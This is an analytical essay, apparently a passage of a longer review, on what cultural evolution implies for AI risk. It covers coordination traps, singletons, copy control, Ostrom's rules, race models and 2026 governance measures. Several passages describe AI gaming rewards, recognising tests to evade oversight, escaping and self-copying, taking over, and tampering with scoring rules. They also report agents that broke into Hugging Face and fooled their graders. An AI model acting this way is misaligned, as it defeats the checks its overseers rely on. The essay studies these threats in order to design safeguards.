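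Waiting for culture to adapt by itself could be worse. In *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, Barrett and Armstrong (2023) criticise the belief that cultural evolution will rescue us because it has done so before. They point to traps in which everyone does the best they can, given what others are doing, and everyone ends up worse off. In a feud, for example, a family that stops taking revenge may look weak and invite more attacks, so the killing continues even if every family wants it to end. Selection can't get people out of these traps because whoever changes first loses, so they have to agree to change together.

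### The ozone treaty as a test

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best-known success of deliberate global cooperation. This treaty limits the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the treaty. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. CFC production has almost ended, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over the coming decades.

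People acted to protect the ozone layer without first seeing another planet lose its own. They relied on a theory and on measurements of partial damage, as Richerson and colleagues say we must. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the campaign against CFCs as an example of countries coordinating without a world government.

However, the treaty also made cooperation worthwhile. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, a fund helped poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and manufacturers could make money by selling the substitutes. Most countries therefore gave up little by joining. The treaty is good evidence that governments can act on foresight, but weaker evidence that they will when it means giving up an important advantage over their rivals.

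A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but the abilities that make an AI system valuable may be the same ones that make it dangerous, in which case there would be no harmless substitute to sell.

Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect and to recover from. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air far from the factories that make them. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer's recovery continued. A secret AI project releases no gas that would reveal it, and it might do irreversible harm before anyone found it.

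Inspectors of AI systems would also need to trust their own software. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on an imaginary disarmament treaty between two nuclear states. Contestants had to write warhead-checking software that looked sound to expert reviewers but secretly gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Software for checking advanced AI would probably be more complicated and have more places to hide such a trick.

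### Can humanity choose its future at all?

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win conflicts with hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

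According to Assadi, three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent states, or a defensive advantage so great that a society could safely ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this kind of protection before farming peoples had ships that could reach them. If competition is bound to win when all three are missing, then

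P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier protections are missing. For example, someone who puts them at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 should think an evolutionary future at least 45% likely, assuming that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. To bring the minimum below 5% with three equal probabilities, someone would have to put each below 37%, and so think each protection at least 63% likely even if the earlier ones were missing. Assadi uses the formula to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't defend any particular estimate.

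The formula depends on competition winning whenever these protections are missing, which may be too strong. Many inefficient practices survive today. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it could help their economies. Assadi replies that the present may be unusual. Most people now live far above subsistence, so societies can tolerate some inefficiency, and technology changes before selection has time to favour the institutions that suit it best. If growth eventually stops, competition may become harsher. This is a reasonable argument about the very long run, but it is little help in predicting what will happen this century.

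An evolutionary future also needn't be bad. Early farmers suffered, but their descendants eventually developed modern medicine. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such futures would be, and so whether they would count as existential catastrophes.

### One decision-maker, many, or the market

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom argued for global control because competition among digital minds might eliminate leisure, art and even consciousness. Anyone who kept these things would fall behind, so no person or country could stop the process alone. Stopping it would require changing what competition rewards everywhere at once.

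*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of the world. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI system. Bostrom accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but he favours a good one because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve.

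A bad singleton would be very hard to remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world where they could see a better way to live, and that the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a good singleton might decay. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that so far all organisations have decayed, and that the only known remedy is for newer ones to replace them, but a singleton would have no competitor to replace it.

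Vallinder thinks cultural evolution gives us reason to be wary of this much control. People are bad at designing institutions from scratch, and much of what works today came from generations of small improvements. He gives the example of European explorers who ran out of food in Australia in 1860 and made bread from nardoo, a plant they had eaten with a local Aboriginal group. They didn't know the full method of preparing it, so they grew weaker as they ate it, and some starved. Aboriginal people had developed the method by trial and error over many generations, and the explorers couldn't work it out for themselves.

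Advanced AI could stop values and institutions from evolving. Values change today partly because rulers die, rival states win wars and soldiers join rebellions. An AI system doesn't age, could preserve its goals exactly, and could replace the soldiers whose support a coup needs. A dominant government with such systems might fix its values indefinitely. Vallinder points out that we find some of the values of almost every earlier era horrifying, and that our descendants will probably think the same about some of ours. He would therefore lock in only features that prevent worse kinds of lock-in and help people find better arrangements. He doubts that even a democratic world government would leave enough room for experiment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, no country allowed researchers to test the early vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers.

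Vallinder's argument is stronger for values than for technologies that could kill everyone. The nardoo method could improve over generations because a badly prepared meal harmed only those who ate it. He makes an exception for reducing the near-term risk of extinction, but reducing that risk may require a good deal of central control.

Hanson thinks humanity has already lost too much variety. A few centuries ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and famine, war and disease eliminated many of those with harmful customs. Today's cultures are merging into one that is rich and peaceful, so bad norms no longer destroy the groups that hold them. Hanson calls this cultural drift and blames it for falling birth rates, which he thinks could eventually bring down civilisation. His proposed remedies include letting capitalism run everything, or governing by a measurable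 long-term goal, such as the date when a million people will live in space, and using betting markets to estimate which policies would bring that date forward.

Hanson worries that there is too little competition between cultures, while Waring and colleagues worry that there is too much between groups. Both could be right, because countries can compete fiercely for markets and weapons while their citizens come to share the same norms. In that case, selection would still favour more powerful technology but would do little to correct mistakes in the values that guide its use.

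In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson hopes that AI could solve cultural drift. Most people don't want capitalism to control more of human life, but they may accept it for AI systems, whose cultures could then adapt through competition. He opposes laws that would force AI to match human culture, because AI systems would then inherit its flaws. He also opposes giving them so many rights that competition couldn't shape them.

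One reader replied that the most obvious adaptation for such cultures would be to do without humans. The reader also objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several different things, including spreading a culture, having children and making a profit. Capitalist societies have low birth rates, so capitalism would be an unlikely way to raise them.

Hanson gives a further reason to be less worried about AI in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants. He argues that AI systems are our descendants because they inherit our culture, though not our DNA. Readers objected that this gives us no reason to care about AI systems as we care about our children, especially if the AI systems replaced them. AI systems also share the world with living people, so the same system could be both a descendant and a rival.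 Hanson's proposal might produce a culture that lasts, but it doesn't guarantee that people would be part of it.

### Variety and the single reckless actor

Bostrom and Vallinder are concerned with different kinds of mistake. Suppose five developers take different approaches to AI safety, each with an independent 10% chance of being catastrophically wrong. If humanity is safe as long as at least one of them is right, the chance of disaster is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a single mistake is enough to destroy everyone, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. One global decision-maker with the same 10% chance of error would face a 10% risk in both cases. Variety therefore greatly reduces the risk when mistakes stay local, but greatly increases it when any one mistake can destroy everyone.

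A common minimum standard could keep some of the benefits of both. If it reduced each developer's chance of a catastrophic mistake to 1%, the total risk would be about 4.9%, and the developers could still differ in everything the standard didn't cover. But the standard itself could be wrong and cause all five to make the same catastrophic mistake. With these invented numbers, a common standard is less risky than a single decision-maker as long as the chance of such a shared mistake is below about 5%.

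Real developers' mistakes wouldn't be independent, since developers hire one another's staff and use similar methods. If their mistakes always coincided, the risk would be 10% whether one error was enough or all five were needed, so having several companies wouldn't protect us.

Whether a mistake stays local depends largely on how easy attack is compared with defence. If other AI systems could contain one that escaped, as Boudry expects, societies could safely try different approaches and copy the best. If attack is much easier than defence, the most careless developer could determine what happens to everyone. Assadi considers it unclear whether future technology will favour attack or defence. Whether a mistake stays local may also depend on the kind of danger. A country that used AI badly in its schools would mostly harm its own pupils, and other countries could learn from the result, but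 an AI system that copied itself onto computers around the world might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake.

Waring and colleagues suggest using peaceful competition to build cooperation, much as scientists compete for research grants and produce knowledge that others can use. Countries could likewise compete to find better methods of controlling AI and then share them. This would preserve variety in how people look for solutions, but getting everyone to adopt them would still be a problem.

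Richerson and colleagues describe a trade-off that makes this harder. Suppose people tend to copy the majority but differ in how willing they are to change. A policy aimed at the most willing persuades many people quickly but has little further effect on everyone else. A policy aimed at the most resistant persuades fewer people at first, but each of them influences others more. For climate change, either approach can help, because every cut in emissions reduces the harm. But if one developer can cause a catastrophe, the policy has to persuade even the most resistant developer, however many others have already agreed.

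## What safety measures follow from the framework, and could they work?

A reluctant developer is easier to persuade if it can be cautious without losing the market. Most of the safety measures that writers have drawn from cultural evolution are meant to make this possible. Some change which AI systems people build. Others restrict copying, change what makes a system or company successful, or apply the same rules to a whole group so that no member gains by being careless.

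### Building safer systems

Hendrycks starts with objectives, the scores that training teaches a system to raise. A badly chosen objective can reward the opposite of what people want. In 1908, he recounts, a dog in Paris pulled a drowning child from the Seine and got a steak as a reward. It rescued several more children before people realised that it was pushing them in. Similarly, an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game kept circling through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the course.

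Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid tying a powerful system to one flawed goal. The system simulates a debate between moral theories, each with seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. For example, utilitarians with 40% of the seats might want to replace people with happier digital minds, while Kantians with 30% would forbid killing but might not care how well people live. The two could agree to keep people alive and make their lives good. But somebody has to allocate the seats, and a company whose system deliberates may lose customers to one whose system does the task without deliberating.

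Giving a system good objectives also doesn't rule out that it will behave well only while people are watching. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Hendrycks therefore wants safeguards inside the system, such as an "artificial conscience", a separate module that examines each action the system considers and blocks the harmful ones. He and his colleagues tried this in text adventure games, where it reduced harmful actions, but a game with a fixed list of bad actions is much easier to police than a company's accounts. He also suggests using other AI systems to inspect a model's inner workings for signs of deception. A check on honesty alone would miss a system that believed a dangerous plan was safe. People deceive themselves too. In one survey that Hendrycks cites, 94% of academics put themselves in the top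 half of their field.

Hendrycks accepts that every safeguard has holes and recommends stacking several, like slices of Swiss cheese. If three independent checks each miss a tenth of dangerous systems, only one in 1,000 gets through. But if 1% of dangerous systems can recognise a test and pass all three, about 1.1% get through, eleven times as many. About nine in ten of those can recognise tests. Extra layers help most when they work differently, for example if one tests a model's behaviour, another examines its weights and a third monitors what it does after release.

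### Controlling copying

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry put most of their hope in controlling reproduction. They would require permission for AI systems to replicate, treat modified versions of models as genetic material, and change the selection pressures on AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in its press release that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". Boudry agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that much depends on who controls reproduction.

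*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on robots that evolve, had already proposed a similar safeguard, in which new robots would come only from one or a few reproduction centres. Staff could count the robots, limit how many were made each day, test them before release, and shut down production with a "kill switch". This is a sensible plan for machines that need a factory, but anyone who has downloaded an AI model's weights can copy the model on any computer with enough memory.

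Imperfect control can stop a population of copies from growing, but it favours the copies that evade it, as incomplete clean-ups do, so enforcement that works in the first year may fail in the fifth. This is the best argument for the word "absolute". Müller and colleagues also argue that when experts think the collapse of society is possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. However, the precautionary principle they quote refers to "cost-effective measures", and they don't estimate how much surveillance complete control would require or how much useful research it would prevent.

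Rana and Singh propose the most practical measures. They say the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be difficult to govern until regulators can measure when a system has become evolvable. They would require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, add-ons and merged models, so that if an add-on had a dangerous fault, investigators could trace everything derived from it. Developers could release a system only if it couldn't rent its own computers or deploy itself. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance.

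Most of these measures use existing technology and would also help with ordinary security. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but they list prohibitions without giving a number for how much persistence or variation is too much. Their scheme would also cover only developers who take part, and revoking a signature would stop a copy only on computers that check signatures.

Hendrycks also advises against giving AI systems legal rights for the next several decades, and against building systems that can suffer and so might deserve them. This is meant to protect people's ability to select among AI systems, because a right not to be switched off would take away the main tool for doing so. The advice about suffering may be hard to follow, because nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system can suffer.

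### Making caution pay

Kristian Rönn, who co-founded the carbon-accounting company Normative, focuses on changing the incentives. In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), he calls selection pressures that reward harmful behaviour "Darwinian demons" and looks for ways to make good behaviour the winning strategy.

One proposal is a market in reputations, in which people forecast how well a company will live up to certain values and gain if their forecasts are accurate. A company with a poor forecast would find it harder to get customers, staff and loans. Unlike ordinary raters, forecasters lose by being wrong, so they have no incentive to flatter a company. But a forecast needs an outcome that somebody can check. No one can collect on a correct forecast of human extinction, so forecasters would have to predict smaller events, such as leaks or failed tests, and companies would learn to avoid those events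 in particular.

His other proposal uses the supply chain. Training an advanced model takes specialised chips, which come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs for the most advanced ones. If these suppliers sold only to developers with good safety records, a careless developer couldn't get the chips it needs to compete. Carbon accounting is a partial precedent, since large firms that report their suppliers' emissions have a reason to ask those suppliers to share emissions data and cut emissions.

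A simple inequality shows what any such incentive has to achieve. Let g be what a developer gains by cutting a corner, q the chance that others find out and respond, and L what it then loses. Caution is cheaper than defection if

qL > g

For example, a developer that skips a month of testing might gain $100 million in early sales. If being caught would cost it $300 million, the chance of being caught must exceed one in three to deter it. A developer that lost access to chips could lose nearly everything, so that threat works even when the chance of being caught is small.

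But suppliers have an incentive not to enforce Rönn's scheme, because a chipmaker that turns away a customer loses the sale at once, and a rival may take it. The scheme therefore works best at points in the supply chain where a supplier has no rival, and it weakens as other countries learn to make chips. It also gives a handful of suppliers great power over who may build AI. And L can't exceed what the developer is worth, so a developer that expects to go bankrupt unless it wins, or to dominate the world economy if it does, may accept any penalty.

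### Keeping human influence over culture

Safety measures for culture start with measuring human influence, because people may not notice that they are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to estimate how disempowered people have become and how to protect their influence. They say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, and that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping disempowerment.

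A government could protect incomes by taxing AI companies heavily and using the money to support people who have lost their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, since it would no longer depend on their work. The tax could therefore speed up citizens' loss of political influence unless they had some other hold over the government.

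Sahoo offers the most detailed plan for culture. Its foundation is an index of human influence with four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- production, the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans
- selection, the share of decisions about what to show people that humans meaningfully oversee
- participation, the share of social time that people spend with people and not with AI
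- diversity, how varied AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture

The index is a weighted average. A country that scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 with equal weights would have an index of 0.65. If any part fell by more than a set amount within a year, regulators would have to investigate, and companies would have to show that they weren't to blame.

Randomly chosen citizens' assemblies, with guaranteed places for minorities and Indigenous communities, would set the weights and limits, and their decisions would bind regulators. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, partly because an assembly that meets on an 18-month cycle could not otherwise keep up. For an AI companion, the rules might ban fake intimacy and require the company to refer dependent users to a human. An international body would help countries recognise one another's standards, so that companies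 that complied would gain access to more markets. This would raise the cost of defection in the inequality.

The diversity measure shows how hard this would be to get right. Sahoo divides the Shannon entropy of AI-made culture by that of human-made culture and caps the result at 1. Shannon entropy is a standard measure of how evenly things are spread across categories. Imagine a country where 80% of human writing is in one language, 15% in a second and 5% in a third. If AI systems wrote 65% in the first, 35% in the second and nothing in the third, they would still get the full score of 1, because their output is more evenly spread. A language could vanish from AI-made culture without setting off the alarm, so regulators would need to check each language separately.

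Sahoo acknowledges other weaknesses. Organised interests could capture the assemblies, poorer countries may lack the staff to run them, and asking what a community values can fix in place an identity that its members are still arguing about. A community might also freely choose AI companions that lower its score, a problem for which Sahoo sees no clean solution. Nobody has tested the scheme. The paper includes formal results, such as a proof that a new product causes no disempowerment while it awaits approval, but that is true simply because the product is not yet on the market.

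### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Many of these proposals depend on competitors restraining one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that have done this, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Because each user gains by taking a little more, economists had often assumed that such resources would be ruined unless a government took charge or someone divided them into private plots.

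The Swiss village of Törbel did neither. A rule from 1517 let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because the villagers already counted the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese. An official could fine families that sent too many and keep half the fine.

Ostrom found eight features that long-lived arrangements tended to have and failed ones tended to lack. The table shows how well each might apply to AI developers.

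| Design principle | In a shared pasture | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which families may graze cows | Few companies can train the most advanced models, but anyone can modify a published one |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Families with more winter fodder send more cows | Developers of more powerful models could face stricter duties |
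| Users help make the rules | Herders vote on them | Developers could vote, but so could everyone else who bears the risk |
| Monitoring | Neighbours count the cows | Outsiders can't see most of what happens in training |
| Graduated penalties | A small fine for a first offence | Suitable for late reports, but the first serious offence could be the last |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A village meeting | Rival companies and states have no shared tribunal |
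| Freedom to organise | The state lets the village run its pasture | Competition law may stop rivals from agreeing to slow down |
| Nested layers | Villages belong to a larger valley association | Company, national and international rules could support one another |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of communities that manage natural resources and found good support overall for these principles. But the studies mostly compare existing communities, and villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to adopt good rules and to look after their forest.

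The biologist David Sloan Wilson, who had worked with Ostrom, explains the principles through multilevel selection. Proportionate contributions, monitoring and penalties keep selfish members from doing better than helpful ones, so selection within the group weakens and selection between groups matters more. In the two-country example of the Price equation, such rules would shrink the negative term, which represents the decline of caution within each country. Since this reasoning doesn't depend on the group sharing a resource such as fish or grass, Wilson expects the principles to help any group whose members need to cooperate.

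In *Multilevel cultural evolution*, Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) turn this into a method for policy. They argue that leaders should choose the welfare of the whole system as the target of selection, encourage varied attempts to reach it, and help the successful ones spread, while recognising that what works in one place may fail in another. They reject both leaving a system alone and planning it in detail from the centre. They would also apply Ostrom's principles to relations between groups, treating companies or nations much as she treated herders.

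Evidence from small groups is encouraging. In 2011, Wilson and two colleagues reported on a school programme in Binghamton, New York, for teenagers who had failed at least three courses the year before. The school assigned students to the programme at random and based it on a version of the design principles. After a year, the programme's students far outperformed the comparison group and did about as well in state exams as the average student in the city. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of villages. But the programme also gave students a relaxed atmosphere and frequent small rewards, so it is unclear how much the design principles contributed.

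### Do the rules scale up?

AI is a promising case in one respect, because only six companies develop the most advanced models, their leaders know one another, and they expect to keep dealing with one another.

Other conditions are less favourable. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, list circumstances that make shared management easier: people can easily monitor the resource, technology and society change at a moderate rate, and the group can easily keep outsiders out. AI development falls far short of the second condition. Törbel's rule lasted because cows ate about as much in 1700 as in 1517, whereas a limit on AI training may be obsolete within a year. States meet the conditions even less well than companies do, because military projects are secret and no higher authority can fine a great power.

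The approach also depends on being able to recover from mistakes. Communities often arrived at good rules after years of overfishing or fights over water, and a pasture can grow back. Graduated penalties likewise assume that an early offence does limited damage and that people learn from it. For AI, they would suit lapses such as failing to report an incident, but the most dangerous acts would need to be prevented.

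A group of developers could also follow all eight principles and still harm everyone else, just as the same rules that protect a fishery can sustain a price-fixing ring. Cooperation among AI companies therefore needs an outside authority to represent the people who share the risk but have no say in the companies' decisions.

Hendrycks proposes something similar for AI systems. He notes that early human groups often joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. AI systems could do the same, with human help, in what he calls an AI "Leviathan", after the ruling power in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Members would watch for any system that sought power and act together to stop it. This would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the members joined forces against people. To keep them loyal, Hendrycks suggests building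 systems that can't work properly unless humans are doing well, but he warns that selection may eventually find a way around this.

### When does safe conduct spread?

Researchers use evolutionary models of AI development to study which strategies companies would copy from one another. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents the basic model. Fernández Domingos and Han also based their AI race experiment on it.

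In a simplified version, two developers race for a prize worth 1. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but if it wins, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability p. The payoffs per unit of time are as follows.

- Two careful developers expect ½ each.
- A careless developer facing a careful one expects s(1 − p), and the careful one gets nothing.
- Two careless developers expect ½s(1 − p) each.

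Both developers are better off being careful if p > 1 − 1/s. But carefulness spreads from an equal mixture of the two strategies only if it earns more on average against that mixture, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless work is 1.5 times as fast as careful work, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads even though it leaves every developer worse off. Above 78%, careful developers win without help. Below 33%, developers gain by taking the risk, so rules that slow them down make them poorer.

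Regulation is therefore most useful in the middle range. Suppose the risk is 50% and inspectors take the whole prize from every careless winner they catch. Carefulness then spreads if they catch more than about 56% of careless winners. Weaker enforcement would cost money and still leave the careless strategy ahead.

The low-risk result is limited because it counts only gains and losses to developers. If a disaster also killed bystanders, society would want caution at a much lower level of risk than developers would. Han, Pereira and colleagues also found that the trap is typical of short races for a large prize. In long races, where companies earn most of their income from their current products, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions.

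*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models developers who can choose whether to sign an agreement to work safely. Penalties apply only to those who sign the agreement and then break it. In the short race, this gave good outcomes at every level of risk, because developers had no reason to sign where caution wasn't worthwhile. The result depends on the penalties, which could come from the other signatories or from an institution.

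Inspectors respond to incentives too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. In the model, rewarding auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies is self-defeating, because once companies behave well around good auditors, there is nothing to catch and auditors stop investing in better methods. It works better to pay auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. Törbel could pay its official out of fines because any villager could check the official's work by counting cows. An AI auditor's skill is harder to judge, and auditors also need to be paid in years when they find few violations.

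Nobody has fitted these models to data on real AI companies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the joint evolution of AI development and regulation as a direction for research. Han and colleagues expect small changes in incentives to have large and lasting effects, because companies can copy and modify AI so quickly. They note that a few participants who always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in some repeated games. A single careful laboratory might have this effect if companies interact repeatedly, but it would lose a short race for a single prize.

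### The measures of 2026

Three recent measures can be judged by whether they make caution cheaper than defection.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is the weakest of these on paper. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It has the signatures that the model of voluntary commitments calls for, but not the penalties. A company that broke it would lose some reputation, but if g is $100 million and the reputational loss is $50 million, defection pays even if everyone finds out.

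An overseer could make breaches of the accord more embarrassing. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). Nvidia's signature could matter more. If the company agreed to sell its best chips only to developers that kept to the accord, that would create the kind of supply-chain incentive Rönn has in mind.

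Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and examine its models as it builds them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. This fits the race experiment, where players tended to follow their rivals, and here OpenAI followed a cautious move.

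Evaluators mainly raise q, the chance of discovery. If discovery costs a company $300 million, raising q from 10% to 90% raises the expected loss from $30 million to $270 million, which is enough to deter the company from skipping a safety measure to save $100 million. If discovery costs only $50 million, the expected loss at 90% is $45 million, which is too little to deter it. The effect of evaluators therefore depends heavily on whether they may publish what they find or delay a release, and on whether the company can dismiss them. Both pledges were less than a month old in early October, and a company that can withdraw a pledge may do so when the evaluators find something serious.

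Illinois's audit law makes outside checks mandatory. Paying for an audit under such a law puts a developer at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors must pay for one too. This is the clearest advantage a law has over a pledge, which covers only the companies that volunteer. Whether the law also makes carelessness expensive depends on how good the audits are and how large the penalties are compared with the profits of an early release. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the market will select for lenient ones, because they will attract more clients.

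The federal government can also undermine a state's law. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Ostrom's seventh principle, local rules seldom last if a higher authority refuses to recognise them.

The measures would work better together. Embedded evaluators could catch what a yearly audit misses, and a statute could add the penalties that a pledge lacks. Even combined, they would mostly restrain American companies. The accord's six signatories are all based in the United States, and a foreign developer that neither sells nor buys chips there would benefit from their caution without having to be as cautious itself.

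## Does cultural evolution explain anything that other accounts of AI risk miss?

Audits, reputations and control over chip sales can steer AI development only while many developers and systems are competing. Someone who expects a single AI system to take over the world within weeks can therefore object to the whole framework, because selection needs a population and there wouldn't be one after the takeover.

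### If one system takes control quickly

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) summarises a scenario from Bostrom in which one AI system gains a decisive advantage over its competitors and extends its lead until it becomes a singleton. Selection between systems then stops, and may have had little time to act before that.

The strong predictions of cultural evolution come from repeated competition, so the framework is much less informative about a race that ends the first time someone pulls ahead. Suppose ten AI projects are racing, and one of them is reckless, which makes it 1.5 times as likely to win as each of the others. Its chance of winning is 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, compared with 10% if recklessness made no difference. Now suppose instead that nobody wins outright and the ten approaches compete for 20 rounds. If the reckless approach leaves 1.5 copies in each round for every copy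 that a careful one leaves, it ends up with 99.7% of the population.

The best reply is that if developers have spent years copying whatever sold best, selection will have shaped every system in the race, including the one that wins. The framework can therefore still explain the years before a takeover. It doesn't help us predict what the winner would do afterwards, or judge whether a sudden takeover is likely, which depends mostly on how fast AI can improve itself.

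*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) makes the much bolder claim that a superintelligence will stop acting altogether unless it is part of an evolutionary process. Menezes uses the example of a puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 grid. A program gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses a point for each move. The shortest solution from the starting position takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. But a program that could rewrite its own scoring rule could give itself an infinite score without ordering any tiles, and would then have no reason to do anything else.

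Menezes thinks every designed superintelligence will eventually tamper with its scoring rule and become inert, since by definition it can defeat any protection humans build around that rule. Evolved systems are different because the ones that stop trying to persist die out. He concludes that stronger protection could be more dangerous, because it would give a designed system more time to start an evolutionary process before it became inert.

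If Menezes is right, evolution is the only lasting source of danger from superintelligence. But his argument depends on which rule the program uses when it decides whether to rewrite itself. Menezes uses the new rule, under which rewriting is the best move. Under the old rule, a program that spends one move on rewriting and leaves the tiles in disorder scores −1, far worse than 98. A program that judges its options by its current goal would therefore leave the goal alone. Estep lists this tendency, known as goal-content integrity, among the standard predictions about goal-directed AI.

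Menezes's argument works better for a system that cares only about the number its scoring software reports. Even that system might not become inert, because it would have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the number. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July put much of their effort into understanding or fooling the software that graded them, which shows that an interest in scores doesn't guarantee passivity. But those agents were not superintelligent, so their behavior doesn't refute Menezes's argument.

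Estep thinks a singleton might be safer because it would have no competitors. Organisms seek ever more resources because they are born into constant competition, whereas an AI system without rivals could maintain a modest defence and stop expanding. He accepts that it might still destroy humanity if it saw people as a threat or if its needs made the Earth uninhabitable. Competition does explain much of why organisms seek resources, but an AI system could seek them for other reasons. If its goal were to prove as many theorems as possible, for example, more computers would help it even if it had no rivals.

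### Is "the fittest spread" an empty claim?

If the fittest variants are defined as the ones that spread most, then "the fittest spread" is true by definition and explains nothing. David Sloan Wilson, who later applied Ostrom's principles to groups in general, raised this problem in 1999. He said we learn nothing by calling the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme if our only evidence is that it is common. *The Trouble with Cultural Evolution*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes the same criticism of memetics, which had no theory of why some memes do better than others.

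Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness risks being circular. If any AI system that spreads at the expense of others counts as selfish, we can't test whether selfish systems spread by counting the ones that did. *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in the study of religion. Some researchers proposed that belief in "high gods" helped people cooperate, but defined high gods as gods who care about cooperation. If they found a society with a powerful god and little cooperation, they could say that its god wasn't a high god.

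Biologists faced this charge long before anyone applied evolution to AI. A common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, is to treat fitness as a propensity to reproduce. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, an animal can be likely to have many offspring even if it dies young in a landslide. Fitness in this sense helps cause reproduction, so it can differ from the number of offspring an animal actually has.

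Measuring a propensity is harder than defining it, and the average number of copies isn't enough. Suppose one AI system leaves two copies every year, and another also averages two but leaves one in odd years and three in even years. If each copy replaces its predecessor and reproduces in the same way, after ten years the first system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and the second has 3⁵ = 243. Growth multiplies from year to year, so a good year doesn't fully make up for an equally bad one. Predicting which AI systems will spread therefore requires considering how many copies they leave in bad years as well as on average.

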